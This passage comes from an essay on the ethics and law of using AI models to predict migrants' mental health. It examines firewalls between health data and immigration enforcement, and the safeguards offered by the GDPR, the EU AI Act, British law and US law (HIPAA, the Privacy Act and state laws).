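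Pozzi and De Proost describe their analysis as conceptual and report no interviews with people who used Karim, so their argument rests on little evidence about those users. The project also hired Syrians to adapt the translations to the Damascus dialect, which gave refugees or their compatriots some say in its language. Many Syrians in Lebanon probably had no other access to a therapist, and it is not obvious that offering them a limited chatbot is less respectful than offering nothing. Today's language models can also converse much more freely than a chatbot from 2016. The company can still be criticized for offering a barely tested tool to people in distress without professional supervision. *Evidence from the frontline*, Elrha's podcast on mental health in crises, suggests building up evidence first and using AI to train and supervise staff, where it has no direct contact with vulnerable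 people.

Karim's users could at least describe their problems in their own words, whereas the Cox's Bazar model uses almost nothing a person would say about their suffering. This is harmless as long as the model's score only helps a health worker decide where to go first, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the score to answer a question the person could have answered.

Suppose a woman asks for counselling and a clerk turns her away because her score is low. The clerk, not the model, has chosen to give more weight to her housing and food supply than to her own words. Similarly, if a man with a high score says that he is grieving for his brother and wants to be left alone, a health worker should not record him as a depressed patient who refuses treatment. People sometimes hide symptoms out of shame, and a good clinician may doubt someone who claims to be fine, but that doubt comes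 from listening to the person, which a score cannot replace. An agency that uses predictions should therefore accept anyone who asks for help, whatever their score.

Questionnaires can displace people's accounts too, since their fixed answers may leave no room for a local expression such as "overthinking". Fricker would call this hermeneutical injustice if people's marginal position were why others lacked the concepts to understand them. Some uses of AI help. The Yonsei review includes a translation system, designed with privacy in mind, that lets refugees speak to a psychiatrist in their own language, so the psychiatrist hears more of what they have to say if the translation is good.

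The stakes would be highest in an asylum interview, where the applicant's own account is often the main evidence. No asylum authority is known to use predicted mental health scores in these interviews. If one did, a high score might help an applicant whom the official was inclined to disbelieve. But officials who got used to seeing high scores might begin to doubt applicants without one. Any such model misses some people with PTSD, so some torture survivors would have to explain their low scores.

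## Whether health data should be closed to immigration enforcement

A clinic cannot reliably promise patients that their data will be used only for their care if immigration officers can lawfully obtain the data. Some philosophers, lawyers and human rights bodies therefore call for a firewall, a legal or organisational barrier between public services and immigration enforcement.

### The argument for a firewall

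The political philosopher Joseph Carens proposed such a firewall in 2008 and defended it again in his book *The Ethics of Immigration* (2013). His argument has four steps:

1. People who are in a country unlawfully still have some basic rights there, including a right to emergency health care.
2. A right is worth little to people who cannot use it without putting themselves in serious danger.
3. If hospitals pass patients' details to immigration officers, undocumented migrants cannot use their right to care without risking deportation.
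4. The state should therefore keep information collected to protect basic rights out of immigration enforcement.

In a chapter published by BBVA OpenMind, Carens supports the first step by pointing out that the police are supposed to protect even undocumented migrants from robbery and murder. He assumes for the sake of argument that states may control immigration and deport undocumented migrants they find, and the firewall removes only some of the ways of finding them.

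*The Case for ‘Firewall’ Protections for Irregular Migrants* (Crépeau and Hastie, 2015) also argues for separating public services from immigration enforcement. Crépeau had already called for this in 2013 as the UN's special rapporteur on the human rights of migrants. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Human Rights of Migrants as Limitations on States’ Control Over Entry*, he wanted immigration authorities to have no access to what public services recorded about immigration status. He also wanted the services not to ask about status unless they had to, which would leave them with less information to disclose.

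The Council of Europe's anti-racism commission, ECRI (2016), recommended a firewall between health services and immigration enforcement in its General Policy Recommendation No. 16. It asks governments to free health services from any duty to report migrants and to prohibit these services from sharing migrants' data with immigration authorities, unless exceptional circumstances set out in law apply. It also opposes enforcement operations at or near health facilities. Limits on reporting and data sharing alone would not help patients who fear being arrested when they arrive at a clinic.

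In the second step of his argument, Carens criticises governments for granting a right that people cannot use, but a government could also solve this problem by abolishing the right. ECRI replies that European states have signed treaties that oblige them to protect the human rights of everyone within their jurisdiction. Elsewhere, the argument may have to rest on the moral claim that sick people should get care whatever their immigration status.

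How much care is covered matters for mental health. Carens mentions emergency care, which would cover someone about to attempt suicide. ECRI adds "other forms of necessary health care", which could include a year of therapy for PTSD. Neither would probably cover screening by a model, since the person flagged has not asked for care and may not need it.

The public-health argument for closing health data to immigration enforcement does not depend on migrants' rights. A man with tuberculosis who avoids clinics because he fears deportation can infect his neighbours, so citizens have a selfish reason to want him treated. ECRI also gives this reason. The argument is weaker for depression, which is not infectious, but citizens can still be harmed. In the American studies described earlier, some citizen children lost their health insurance and some citizen households gave up benefits when enforcement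 increased.

The strength of this argument depends on the evidence that data sharing keeps people from care and that a firewall would bring them back. The research on avoidance showed that fear of records is hard to separate from fear of arrest, and that some patients do not believe assurances even when they are true.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, co-author of the critique of consent discussed earlier, has a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which explains why sharing data can be wrong even when they are not secret. It describes any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A flow violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting in which people gave the information.

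When the US government sent Medicaid patients' addresses to ICE, it gave the same information to a new recipient on different terms. British ministers defended sharing NHS patients' addresses by arguing that addresses were less private. On Nissenbaum's view, that doesn't justify the sharing, because people can reasonably tell a doctor something and withhold it from a deportation officer.

A government can try to change the norms by announcing new ones. Someone who enrols in Medicaid after reading that ICE may receive their address cannot object that they were not told. Nissenbaum therefore also asks whether a new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. Giving addresses to ICE does not help doctors treat patients and probably drives some patients away. A supporter of enforcement could reply that society has other purposes besides health care, and Nissenbaum's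 theory does not settle how to weigh those purposes against it.

The theory more clearly supports keeping the old promise for data that people gave under it. A government that wants new terms can apply them to data it collects from then on.

Sharing a prediction departs further from the terms on which people gave their data. A family in Cox's Bazar that answers questions about food has not told anyone that the mother may be depressed. If an immigration office received a prediction of her depression, it would have information the family never gave, for a purpose they had never heard of.

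### The case for sharing

Oberman (2014), in *The Ethics of Immigration symposium*, objects that Carens accepts that states have the right to control immigration but ignores why people care about it. Many believe that immigration control is part of national self-determination and protects citizens' jobs, welfare and security. For them, a firewall has a drawback that Carens does not weigh, because it hampers enforcement. Oberman favours open borders and thinks a convincing case for the firewall has to start by challenging immigration restrictions.

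Oberman imagines Anna, who has recently arrived in a country without permission and has cancer. If she goes to hospital, she may get some immediate attention, but the state will soon deport her. If her home country offers the same treatment, she can get it there, so Oberman thinks she is responsible for the consequences if she stays and avoids hospitals. If her home country does not offer it, she will die without treatment abroad. But so will other cancer patients there, and Carens would not say that a state violates their rights by refusing to let them in. Oberman sees no morally relevant difference between those patients and Anna, who is already inside the border.

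The first half of this argument does not work for many refugees and undocumented migrants. If Anna has PTSD because the police in her home country tortured her, a clinic there is no substitute. She may also have a good asylum claim, whereas Oberman assumes she has no right to stay. The argument also depends on the state identifying the right people, which the US government failed to do when it sent ICE the records of refugees and citizens.

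The second half is harder to answer. But if being inside the border made no difference, the state would owe Anna no more protection from robbery than it owes someone living in her home country, and few people believe that. A state that has power over someone seems to owe them something in return, though this does not show how much medical care it owes them. Oberman is right that a firewall makes immigration law harder to enforce. How much harder depends on how many people immigration officers could find only through health data.

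Supporters of sharing can also point out that public agencies routinely exchange data, for example to detect fraud. If a health programme may check a patient's income with the tax office, it seems odd to forbid it to exchange data with the immigration office. But checking whether someone qualifies for a programme is different from using the programme to find people to deport. *Firewalls* (Hermansson, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) notes that patient confidentiality also limits what the police can learn about any patient. If hospitals withhold a shoplifter's address from the police but give an undocumented patient's address to immigration officers, they treat unlawful residence as worse than theft.

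*The Elusive Rights of an Invisible Population* (2008), a reply to Carens, calls the position "dualist" because the state guarantees migrants certain rights while refusing them legal residence. It describes the idea as appealing at first sight but warns that it has serious problems of coherence and feasibility. However, states already do something similar in criminal trials, where the government may pay both the prosecutor and the defence lawyer but does not let the prosecutor read the defence lawyer's notes. Feasibility is the greater worry, since even a court order did not keep protected Medicaid data away from ICE.

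The strongest argument for sharing may be that elected legislatures should decide the trade-off. The Office of Refugee Resettlement's *Unaccompanied Children Program Foundational Rule; Update To Accord With Statutory Requirements* (2025) relies on this argument to drop the agency's ban on sharing the immigration status of children's sponsors. An act of Congress forbids officials to restrict the exchange of such information, and according to the rule, "no amount of public input" could let an agency overrule Congress. An agency's promise of confidentiality offers little protection if the law does not allow the agency to make it. But the act concerns citizenship and immigration status, so this reasoning does not extend to diagnoses or therapy notes.

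Carens distinguishes who has the authority to decide a policy from whether the policy is right. A legislature can have the authority and still decide badly, and the people most affected cannot vote. Legislatures have also chosen firewalls. Italian law guarantees that hospitals will not report undocumented patients, according to EJIL: Talk!. German law requires public bodies to report undocumented migrants but has exempted schools since 2011.

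The case for closing health data to immigration enforcement is easiest to make for therapy notes. Kevin Euceda stopped talking about his past once he knew who might read what he said, and other patients would do the same if immigration officers had a general policy of reading therapy notes. The officers would soon gain little from the notes, and therapy would suffer for as long as the policy lasted.

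### Sharing addresses only

A government might accept all this and ask only for addresses, as the Home Office did and as the December 2025 Medicaid order allows. This is better for patients, because a child's account of gang violence stays out of court and no official learns from the notes who has PTSD.

It does not answer Carens's argument, which is about the risk of deportation. An address is the item in the file that most increases that risk. Swedish border police once asked social services in Malmö for the addresses of more than 200 undocumented migrants. Hermansson and colleagues report that this request and a police raid on a church summer camp led to the deportation of several people, often to countries where their families had not lived for years.

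An address can also reveal a diagnosis if the recipient knows which organization it came from. A list of addresses from a trauma clinic suggests that everyone on it has been treated for trauma. If an aid agency exports the addresses of people its model has flagged, the list reveals the predictions even if it contains no scores.

It is also hard to limit a government to addresses alone. In August 2025 the judge in a lawsuit brought by states said US officials appeared to have given ICE "unfettered access" to information about all Medicaid patients, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump HHS Blocked From Providing Medicaid Data to ICE*. The limits came later, from that lawsuit, and protect only people in the states that sued.

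ICE argued that migrants must typically give the government their address anyway. If the government already has a patient's address, sharing it again adds little to either enforcement or the patient's risk. The policy is worthwhile for ICE when it provides addresses the agency could not easily get elsewhere, and the patients at those addresses have the most to lose from sharing.

### An exception for danger

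A firewall could sometimes protect a dangerous person, but a therapist can respond to an urgent threat without sending anything to immigration authorities. If a patient says he will kill his former partner tonight, the therapist should warn the partner and the police, whatever the patient's immigration status. A deportation hearing in three months would come too late to protect the partner.

ECRI also allows an authority to seek protected data outside such emergencies if it has a specific authorisation based on national security or on reasonable suspicion that a named person is involved in crime. This excludes bulk transfers like the Medicaid files. But some countries treat unlawful residence itself as a crime, and there the exception could cover almost every undocumented patient. ECRI objects to criminalising migration, but its exception would be safer if it expressly left out immigration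 offences.

Kevin's case shows how an exception for danger can expand, because the word is vague enough for an official to apply it to a boy who thought about hitting someone with a ball. A limit on who receives the information is easier to enforce, because an auditor can check whether a file went to ICE without judging how dangerous anyone was.

A narrow exception would therefore apply only when a clinician who knows the patient believes that someone will probably suffer serious harm soon. The clinician could tell only people who could prevent the harm, and only what they need to know. Nobody could use the information later in an immigration case. ECRI wants courts to be able to review exceptions. In an emergency, they could do so only afterwards.

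A prediction alone could rarely meet this standard. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 migrants will seriously injure someone in the next month, and that a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which is better than the Cox's Bazar models. It would flag nine of the ten, along with 999 people who will not injure anyone. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. The specificity would have to be about 99.9% for even half of the flags to be correct.

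The models described earlier also estimate symptoms of depression or PTSD, which are not a threat to anyone. When a model predicts a high risk of suicide, a clinician has good reason to talk to the person that day. If the person then describes a plan, the clinician can arrange crisis care on that basis. Telling immigration officers would not make the person any safer.

### Disclosure at the patient's request

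Some migrants want immigration authorities to see evidence about their mental health. A psychiatrist's report can support an account of torture or explain why an asylum seeker confuses dates. It can also help a detainee win release by showing that detention is worsening a serious illness. Shawn Sidhu, a psychiatrist quoted in *APA Condemns Use of Therapy Records in Immigration Cases*, has evaluated asylum seekers in detention centres and trained more than 500 mental health providers to do so. Sidhu also condemned the use of detained children's therapy notes against them. These positions are consistent because the asylum seeker chooses the evaluation and knows its purpose.

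A total ban on sharing could therefore harm the people it is meant to protect. Read literally, ECRI's recommendation is close to a total ban, because it would prohibit sharing data about suspected undocumented migrants with immigration authorities "for any purposes" outside exceptional circumstances. Other passages mention only immigration control and enforcement, so ECRI probably did not mean to stop a hospital from supporting a patient's asylum claim. A law based on the recommendation should explicitly allow this.

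The simplest solution is for the clinic to give the report to the patient or their lawyer, who can decide whether to submit it. If possible, a clinician other than the patient's therapist should write it, so that the therapy notes can stay closed. Kevin's lawyer might have wanted to quote the note saying that Kevin had gone to calm down, but using one helpful passage can give the government an argument for seeing the rest.

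A detainee may agree to almost any disclosure that offers a chance of release, so the lawyer should explain what a medical report could reveal and how the government might use it. Officials should not routinely ask for medical evidence or hold its absence against an applicant. Otherwise, applicants would have to choose between the privacy of their therapy and their asylum claim.

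## Data protection law in Europe and the United States

How well the law protects a migrant from an unwanted prediction depends on the country and on who makes the prediction. Suppose a reception centre for asylum seekers uses a model to estimate who probably has PTSD. One version of the model uses answers from the arrival interview, and another analyses a voice recording. The centre wants to offer an appointment with a psychologist to everyone the model flags. The legal questions are whether the centre may do this and whether the officials who decide on asylum or deportation may see the flags.

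### Health data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It protects people whatever their nationality or legal status, so an undocumented migrant has the same rights under it as a citizen. If UNHCR ran the centre, its immunity would normally prevent anyone from enforcing the GDPR against it.

Article 9 forbids organisations from processing data about health and several other sensitive matters unless one of ten exceptions applies. A model's prediction about someone's mental health almost certainly counts as health data, as a psychologist's diagnosis does, because the EU's Court of Justice reads the article broadly. In a Lithuanian case from 2022 (C-184/20), the head of a publicly funded organisation objected to a law that put declarations of interests online, including the names of declarants' partners. A partner's name is not sensitive in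 itself, but readers could work out the declarant's sexual orientation from it. The Court ruled that publishing data that can indirectly reveal a sensitive fact counts as processing sensitive data.

In 2024 the Court applied similar reasoning to orders from an online pharmacy (C-21/23), even though customers may be buying medicine for someone else. An inference can therefore be protected even if it is uncertain. A flag for probable PTSD should count as health data even if most such flags are wrong.

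These rulings do not settle when the model's inputs also become health data. Family size, for example, does not reveal PTSD on its own, but it may help a model predict it. A more workable reading is that ordinary answers become health data once an organisation uses them to infer someone's health. Treating every fact with some predictive value as health data would extend Article 9 to almost everything known about an asylum seeker. Under the narrower reading, the centre would need an exception once it runs the model, but not when it asks about family size to allocate rooms.

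### Consent and the alternatives

The centre needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 as well as an exception under Article 9. Consent could meet both requirements, but only if people give it freely. The GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if the organisation is a public authority.

The Court of Justice has expressed the same doubt about asylum seekers. Hungary had rejected the asylum claim of a Nigerian man who said he was gay, after a psychologist's personality tests did not confirm his sexual orientation. The Court ruled in 2018 (C-473/16) that authorities may not use such tests to establish an applicant's sexual orientation. It also said that officials may not base their decision solely on an expert's report, and that an applicant's consent is not necessarily free, given the pressure he is under. An asylum seeker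 asked to record his voice for a PTSD model is under much the same pressure, although the case itself did not concern PTSD.

A public reception centre could instead rely on its public task under Article 6 and on the exception for health care under Article 9, which covers diagnosis and treatment. A charity without a public task would have to rely on its legitimate interests under Article 6. The exception for someone's vital interests would rarely help, because it applies only when the person cannot consent, for example because they are unconscious.

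The health care exception applies only if the people who handle the data are under a duty of professional secrecy, as psychologists are. The centre therefore could not use it to send its flags to the asylum office. The government would need another exception, such as a law that serves a substantial public interest, is proportionate and contains safeguards for the people affected. An official could not get the list just by asking for it, but this protection is weaker than a firewall because a parliament can pass such a law.

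Having a legal basis is not enough. Article 5 also sets general principles for all processing, and several of them would restrict the centre:

- **Purpose limitation:** The centre may reuse interview answers only for a compatible purpose. Offering care is much closer to the original purpose of looking after new arrivals than testing whether someone's asylum story is true.
- **Data minimisation:** If the voice recording hardly improves the predictions, the centre should not make it.
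- **Accuracy:** If the model were no better than the Cox's Bazar PTSD model, most of its flags would be wrong. An entry reading "PTSD" would therefore usually be false, whereas "invited to see a psychologist" would be true.
- **Storage limitation:** Once the psychologist has seen the person, there is little reason to keep the score.

Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Large-scale use of health data is one of its examples. The centre would have to describe the model, explain why the model is necessary and set out how it will reduce the risks. If the remaining risk were high, the centre would have to consult the data protection authority before going ahead. A good assessment would also say what staff should do if the deportation authority asked for the list.

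### Scores that decide for people

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. In 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

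A company that sold PTSD scores to an asylum office would be in a similar position to SCHUFA if officials nearly always followed its scores. Article 22 seems less likely to apply to the people the reception centre's model flags, because a psychologist sees each of them and makes an independent judgement. Nobody reviews the people it does not flag, so if they have no other way to get an appointment, the model's output alone determines that they will not get one. Guidance from data protection authorities treats decisions about access to health services as significant, so Article 22 may well apply to these people. The centre can avoid this problem by giving an appointment to anyone who asks.

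Where Article 22 does apply, the decision may use health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The person can also ask for an explanation. In an Austrian credit-scoring case in 2025 (C-203/22), the Court ruled that the company must explain intelligibly how it used the person's data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. Such an explanation would be easy to give for a weighted sum of 17 facts and much harder for a large neural network. Matlin and colleagues do not think "explainable AI" justifies automated decisions about migrants' status or health until there is clear evidence that it is safe and trustworthy.

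### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed changes to the AI Act and the GDPR, known together as the Digital Omnibus. The changes to the AI Act became law in July 2026, but those to the GDPR are still under negotiation, so the rules described above remain in force.

A leaked draft contained the most important change for predictions. It would have limited the special protection of Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would have undone much of the Lithuanian ruling. A flag inferred from answers about family and travel might then have lost that protection. The Commission removed the change before the formal proposal, and the chair of the EU's data protection board said she was "quite relieved", according to Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

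The Commission did propose to loosen Article 22. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, a company could use a fully automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision instead. This would make little difference to an asylum seeker in a public reception centre, who has no contract with it, but it could matter to a migrant applying for private health insurance. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). (EDRi is a network of digital rights groups.)

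EU member states agreed on their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data but make it easier to train AI, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They now have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the changes would create "massive loopholes for AI".

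In an earlier analysis, EDRi (2026) criticised a part of the Commission's proposal that would let sensitive data stay in an AI system if removing them took disproportionate effort. It also warned that a broader definition of scientific research could let companies reuse data for commercial AI. If a developer trained a model on asylum seekers' interviews under these rules, an interview someone gave to get a bed could end up in a commercial product, and that person might not be able to have it removed.

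### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their intended use. It bans some uses and classifies others as high-risk, for which developers and users must meet requirements such as data quality, documentation and human oversight.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the Act's ban on emotion recognition, which took effect in February 2025, covers only workplaces and education. The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, but the Commission reads it so narrowly that software for detecting burnout or depression at work or in schools remains illegal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025). A school for refugee children therefore could not use a voice model to find pupils who need a counsellor. Border guards, however, may use software that analyses travellers'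 voices for signs of lying, as long as no other law forbids it.

The law treats schools and workplaces strictly because pupils and employees cannot easily refuse. Asylum seekers find it at least as hard to refuse, so leaving borders out of the ban is hard to defend.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* notes that this does not cover inferring emotions from written text. The version of the PTSD model that uses interview answers would therefore fall outside the definition, and so would software that looks for sadness in social media posts.

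It is less clear whether a voice model that detects PTSD recognises emotions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) say that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition. This is hard to reconcile with treating depression detection in schools as banned emotion recognition. Perhaps the Commission means only physical illness, since it uses the example of sickness to illustrate an exception for physical states such as pain and fatigue. The answer matters less for an asylum seeker, because a system that uses biometric data to sort people by their health is high-risk either way. According to the draft, such a system would also need an assessment by an outside body, unlike most other high-risk systems.

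### High-risk uses in asylum and migration

The Act lists four high-risk uses by or on behalf of migration authorities: lie detection, assessing risks that a person poses, detecting or identifying people, and helping to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence. Whether a PTSD model falls within this list depends on how the authority intends to use it.

If an asylum official uses the flag to judge whether an applicant's account of torture is credible, the system is high-risk because it helps to examine the application. *Migration, asylum and border control management*, from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, also gives the examples of software that assesses the plausibility of personal narratives or looks for discrepancies with earlier statements. Such software could particularly harm people with PTSD, who may confuse dates or leave out the worst events the first time they are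 asked.

Software that only transcribes, translates or neutrally summarises an interview can be exempt from the high-risk rules. It loses this exemption if it assesses credibility or adds anything the applicant did not mention. The language models described earlier can summarise an interview and list possible symptoms in the same answer. A summary of what the applicant said about nightmares could be exempt, but adding "probable PTSD" would probably end the exemption.

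The category for risk assessment covers a "health risk" only if a person poses it. The AI Act Service Desk's only detailed example concerns infectious disease. The wording would cover an authority that used a PTSD flag to portray someone as dangerous and detain them, but not one that used the flag to find people who need protection, because PTSD is then a risk to the person. The second use is more benign, but a missed case could still leave a torture survivor in detention without help.

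Other parts of the Act may fill this gap. Systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential health services are high-risk, so the reception centre's model could be high-risk if only flagged people can see a psychologist. The European Commission also gives the example of a high-risk chatbot that assesses the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service. Software that predicts or diagnoses a disease for medical purposes usually counts as a medical device, which brings it under separate safety rules and can also make it high-risk under the Act.

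A system that ranks places instead of people falls outside the AI Act's migration category. The AI Act Service Desk gives the example of a system that flags a whole flight as a health risk, after which officials test every passenger. This system is out of scope because officials treat all the passengers the same way. A model that ranked reception centres by predicted need for counsellors would be out of scope for a similar reason. But a system is in scope if the group's risk is then applied to a named person, even if ordinary software without AI does that step.

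The Act also rules out some uses of AI at borders. The European Commission warns that scoring migrants' general trustworthiness over time, based on physical reactions or online activity, may amount to social scoring, which is banned. According to Recital 60 of the Act, governments must never use AI to get around the Refugee Convention or the ban on returning people to danger. But the Act does not ban software that analyses stress in a traveller's voice merely because the software misinterprets it. Legal software could therefore give a poor credibility score to a woman who trembles because a uniform reminds her of her torturers.

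Migration authorities get some exceptions to the rules on high-risk systems. They register these systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see, and if they develop a system themselves, its technical documentation stays on their premises. Regulators can inspect both the database entries and the documentation. Another exception allows authorities to drop a second human check, but only for biometric identification, so it would not apply to the PTSD model. The secrecy may matter most in practice, because lawyers can hardly challenge a system they don't know exists.

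### When the AI Act's rules apply

Most of this protection does not apply yet. The high-risk rules for migration were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came out of the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices will take effect on 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the list of high-risk uses in migration.

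The delay was mainly due to late technical standards, which are supposed to tell developers how to meet the requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The first standard appeared only in October 2026. The Commission's guidelines were also still a draft, with comments due by 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

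Older systems get more time. If the reception centre started using its model in 2026 and did not significantly change the design, the rules would not apply to it in December 2027. A public authority would have to comply by 2 August 2030, but a private charity using the model on its own account might never have to. The European Union has clarified that this grace period covers a type of system, not just an individual copy. An asylum agency that had introduced the model in one centre could therefore extend it to others in 2028 under the old conditions. AI components of the EU's large migration databases, such as the one for asylum seekers' fingerprints, have until the end of 2030 if they are in use before August 2027.

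The amendment also made it easier to check models for bias. Even for systems that are not high-risk, developers and users may exceptionally process sensitive data to find and correct bias if no other data will do. The reception centre could use this rule to check whether its model misses more cases among Afghans than among Syrians. It would have to restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them afterwards. The rule would not give asylum officials a right to see them.

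### Health and vulnerability checks at the border

In some cases, EU law requires officials to look for mental health problems. The Screening Regulation, which has applied since 12 June 2026, covers people who arrive at the EU's external border without meeting the entry conditions, including those rescued at sea. It also covers people found inside the EU after an unauthorised crossing. Screening may take up to seven days at the border and three days inside the EU.

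Medical staff carry out a preliminary health check to find out whether someone needs care or isolation, although they may decide from a person's general condition that no further check is necessary. Specially trained staff then look for signs that someone is vulnerable, stateless or a victim of torture, or has special needs. Anyone who shows such signs should receive timely support. The regulation leaves these checks to people and does not mention using a model to predict PTSD. Staff could use a model's score to help decide whom to talk to for longer, but the score could not replace the check.

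A positive result can help an asylum seeker. Under the EU's new asylum rules, authorities must not use the fast border procedure, which often involves detention, if there are medical reasons against it, including mental health reasons. A separate rule lets the asylum office arrange a medical examination for signs of past persecution, but only with the applicant's consent. If the applicant refuses, the office can still decide the claim.

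Officials enter relevant information from both checks on a form, which goes to the authority handling the person's asylum claim or return. The person can see most of the form and point out errors. Sharing health information in this way is close to the opposite of a firewall. It makes sense when the authority itself has to arrange support, such as a longer interview or a place outside detention, but the authority needs to know only what support the person requires. A note such as "needs breaks during the interview" would often be enough, without a PTSD score.

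PTSD is also hard to detect during a few days at a border. Someone who has just survived a shipwreck may be sleepless and terrified without having the disorder, which doctors diagnose only after symptoms have lasted more than a month. A model trained on people who have lived in a centre for a year may flag far too many new arrivals.

### Britain's immigration exemption

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so the reception centre would face similar rules on health data there. But the Data Protection Act 2018 contains an immigration exemption, which lets the government refuse people certain rights where respecting them would be likely to prejudice effective immigration control. These include the rights to be told how their data are used, to see the data, to have them deleted and to object to their use. The exemption does not remove the need for a legal basis or the special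 protection of health data. People also keep the right to have errors corrected, although this right is hard to use for someone who is not allowed to see the file.

The Open Rights Group and the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, challenged the exemption in court. In May 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled it unlawful because the legislation lacked the safeguards that the GDPR requires for such restrictions. The government amended the exemption in 2022 but left most of the safeguards to a policy document, which ministers could change more easily than a law. The High Court found this insufficient in March 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in December.

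The version in force since March 2024 puts safeguards into the legislation itself. The Home Office must decide case by case, and separately for each right it wants to refuse. It must consider the person's vulnerability and Britain's obligations under the Refugee Convention, and record its decision. It must normally tell the person that it has used the exemption, unless telling them would harm immigration control.

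For an asylum seeker with a PTSD score, these rulings have improved the procedure more than the outcome. The Home Office can no longer routinely refuse access to everyone. It may still withhold a score in an individual case, sometimes without disclosing that it has done so, although it would struggle to show that telling a torture survivor their own PTSD score would harm immigration control.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also changed British rules on automated decisions. It allows such decisions in more situations but keeps a stricter test for those based on sensitive data, so it would give users of the PTSD model little extra freedom.

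The Home Office also has to carry out impact assessments, and has not always done them well. In March 2024 the data protection regulator found that the department had failed to properly assess the privacy risks of a pilot that tracked up to 600 migrants with GPS ankle tags. The regulator issued a warning and an enforcement notice after the pilot had ended, too late to prevent the data collection.

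### HIPAA and the Privacy Act

In the United States, legal protection for health data depends mainly on who holds them. The health privacy rules known as HIPAA bind health insurers, clearing houses that process medical bills, care providers that bill electronically, and companies that handle data for any of these. The rules cover information about a patient's "past, present, or future" mental health, so they would protect the PTSD model's flags if a hospital ran the model, but not if a shelter that is not a health care provider ran it. HIPAA also does not apply to most university researchers, app developers or asylum officials.

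HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, but defines them narrowly as a mental health professional's notes on what was said in counselling, kept apart from the rest of the medical record. The notes lose the extra protection if the therapist types them into the general record. Diagnoses, symptoms, treatment plans and test results never have it. A model's PTSD score would therefore get only HIPAA's ordinary protection, even if the model calculated it from a recording of a therapy session.

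That ordinary protection has several exceptions for law enforcement. A hospital may disclose records in response to a court order, a judge's warrant or certain administrative demands. It may also give officers details such as a name, an address and dates of treatment to help them identify or locate a suspect. This exception probably does not cover someone who has only overstayed a visa, because that is normally a civil matter and not a crime. HIPAA usually permits these disclosures without requiring them, so a hospital can refuse an officer who merely asks, but a court order is legally binding.

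People in immigration detention have less protection. HIPAA lets health care providers give a custodial institution information it needs for a detainee's care or for the safety of others. The law's definition of people in custody includes "aliens detained awaiting deportation". Providers may therefore tell guards that a detainee is at risk of suicide. The rule does not clearly prevent the institution from later using the information against the detainee.

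The Privacy Act of 1974 governs records held by federal agencies. It generally forbids agencies to disclose a person's records without consent, with many exceptions, and lets people see and correct their records. But it protects only citizens and permanent residents. A 2015 law extended some of its rights to citizens of certain allied countries, mainly in Europe, which leaves out most refugees. If DHS ran the PTSD model itself, an asylum seeker would have no right under the Privacy Act to see or correct the score. They could request it under the Freedom of Information Act, which anyone can use, but that law includes no right to have errors corrected.

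A separate regulation on the confidentiality of asylum applications mainly prevents officials from revealing a claim to outsiders, such as the government the applicant fled. Other US officials can still see the file for purposes such as deciding the claim or defending the decision in court. The regulation would therefore protect a Syrian applicant's PTSD score reasonably well from Syria's government, but much less from ICE's lawyers.

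### State laws

Some states have gone further. California's SB 81, signed in September 2025, added patients' immigration status and place of birth to what the state's medical privacy law protects. It also forbids health care providers to disclose medical information for immigration enforcement without a court order or a judge's warrant, as far as federal law allows. California had already extended its medical privacy law to mental health apps, including information about a user's "inferred or diagnosed" disorder, and "inferred" should cover a prediction.

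Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 explicitly protects health information that organisations derive from other data, including by machine learning. It also covers non-profit organisations, so it could apply to a shelter that HIPAA does not cover but that predicted PTSD from answers about housing. The shelter would generally need consent to collect such data for anything beyond the service the person had requested, and separate consent to share them. But the law exempts government agencies.

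Other states have moved in the opposite direction. In 2024, Texas followed Florida in having hospitals collect information on patients' immigration status. In such states, patients may be safest declining to answer, where this is allowed.

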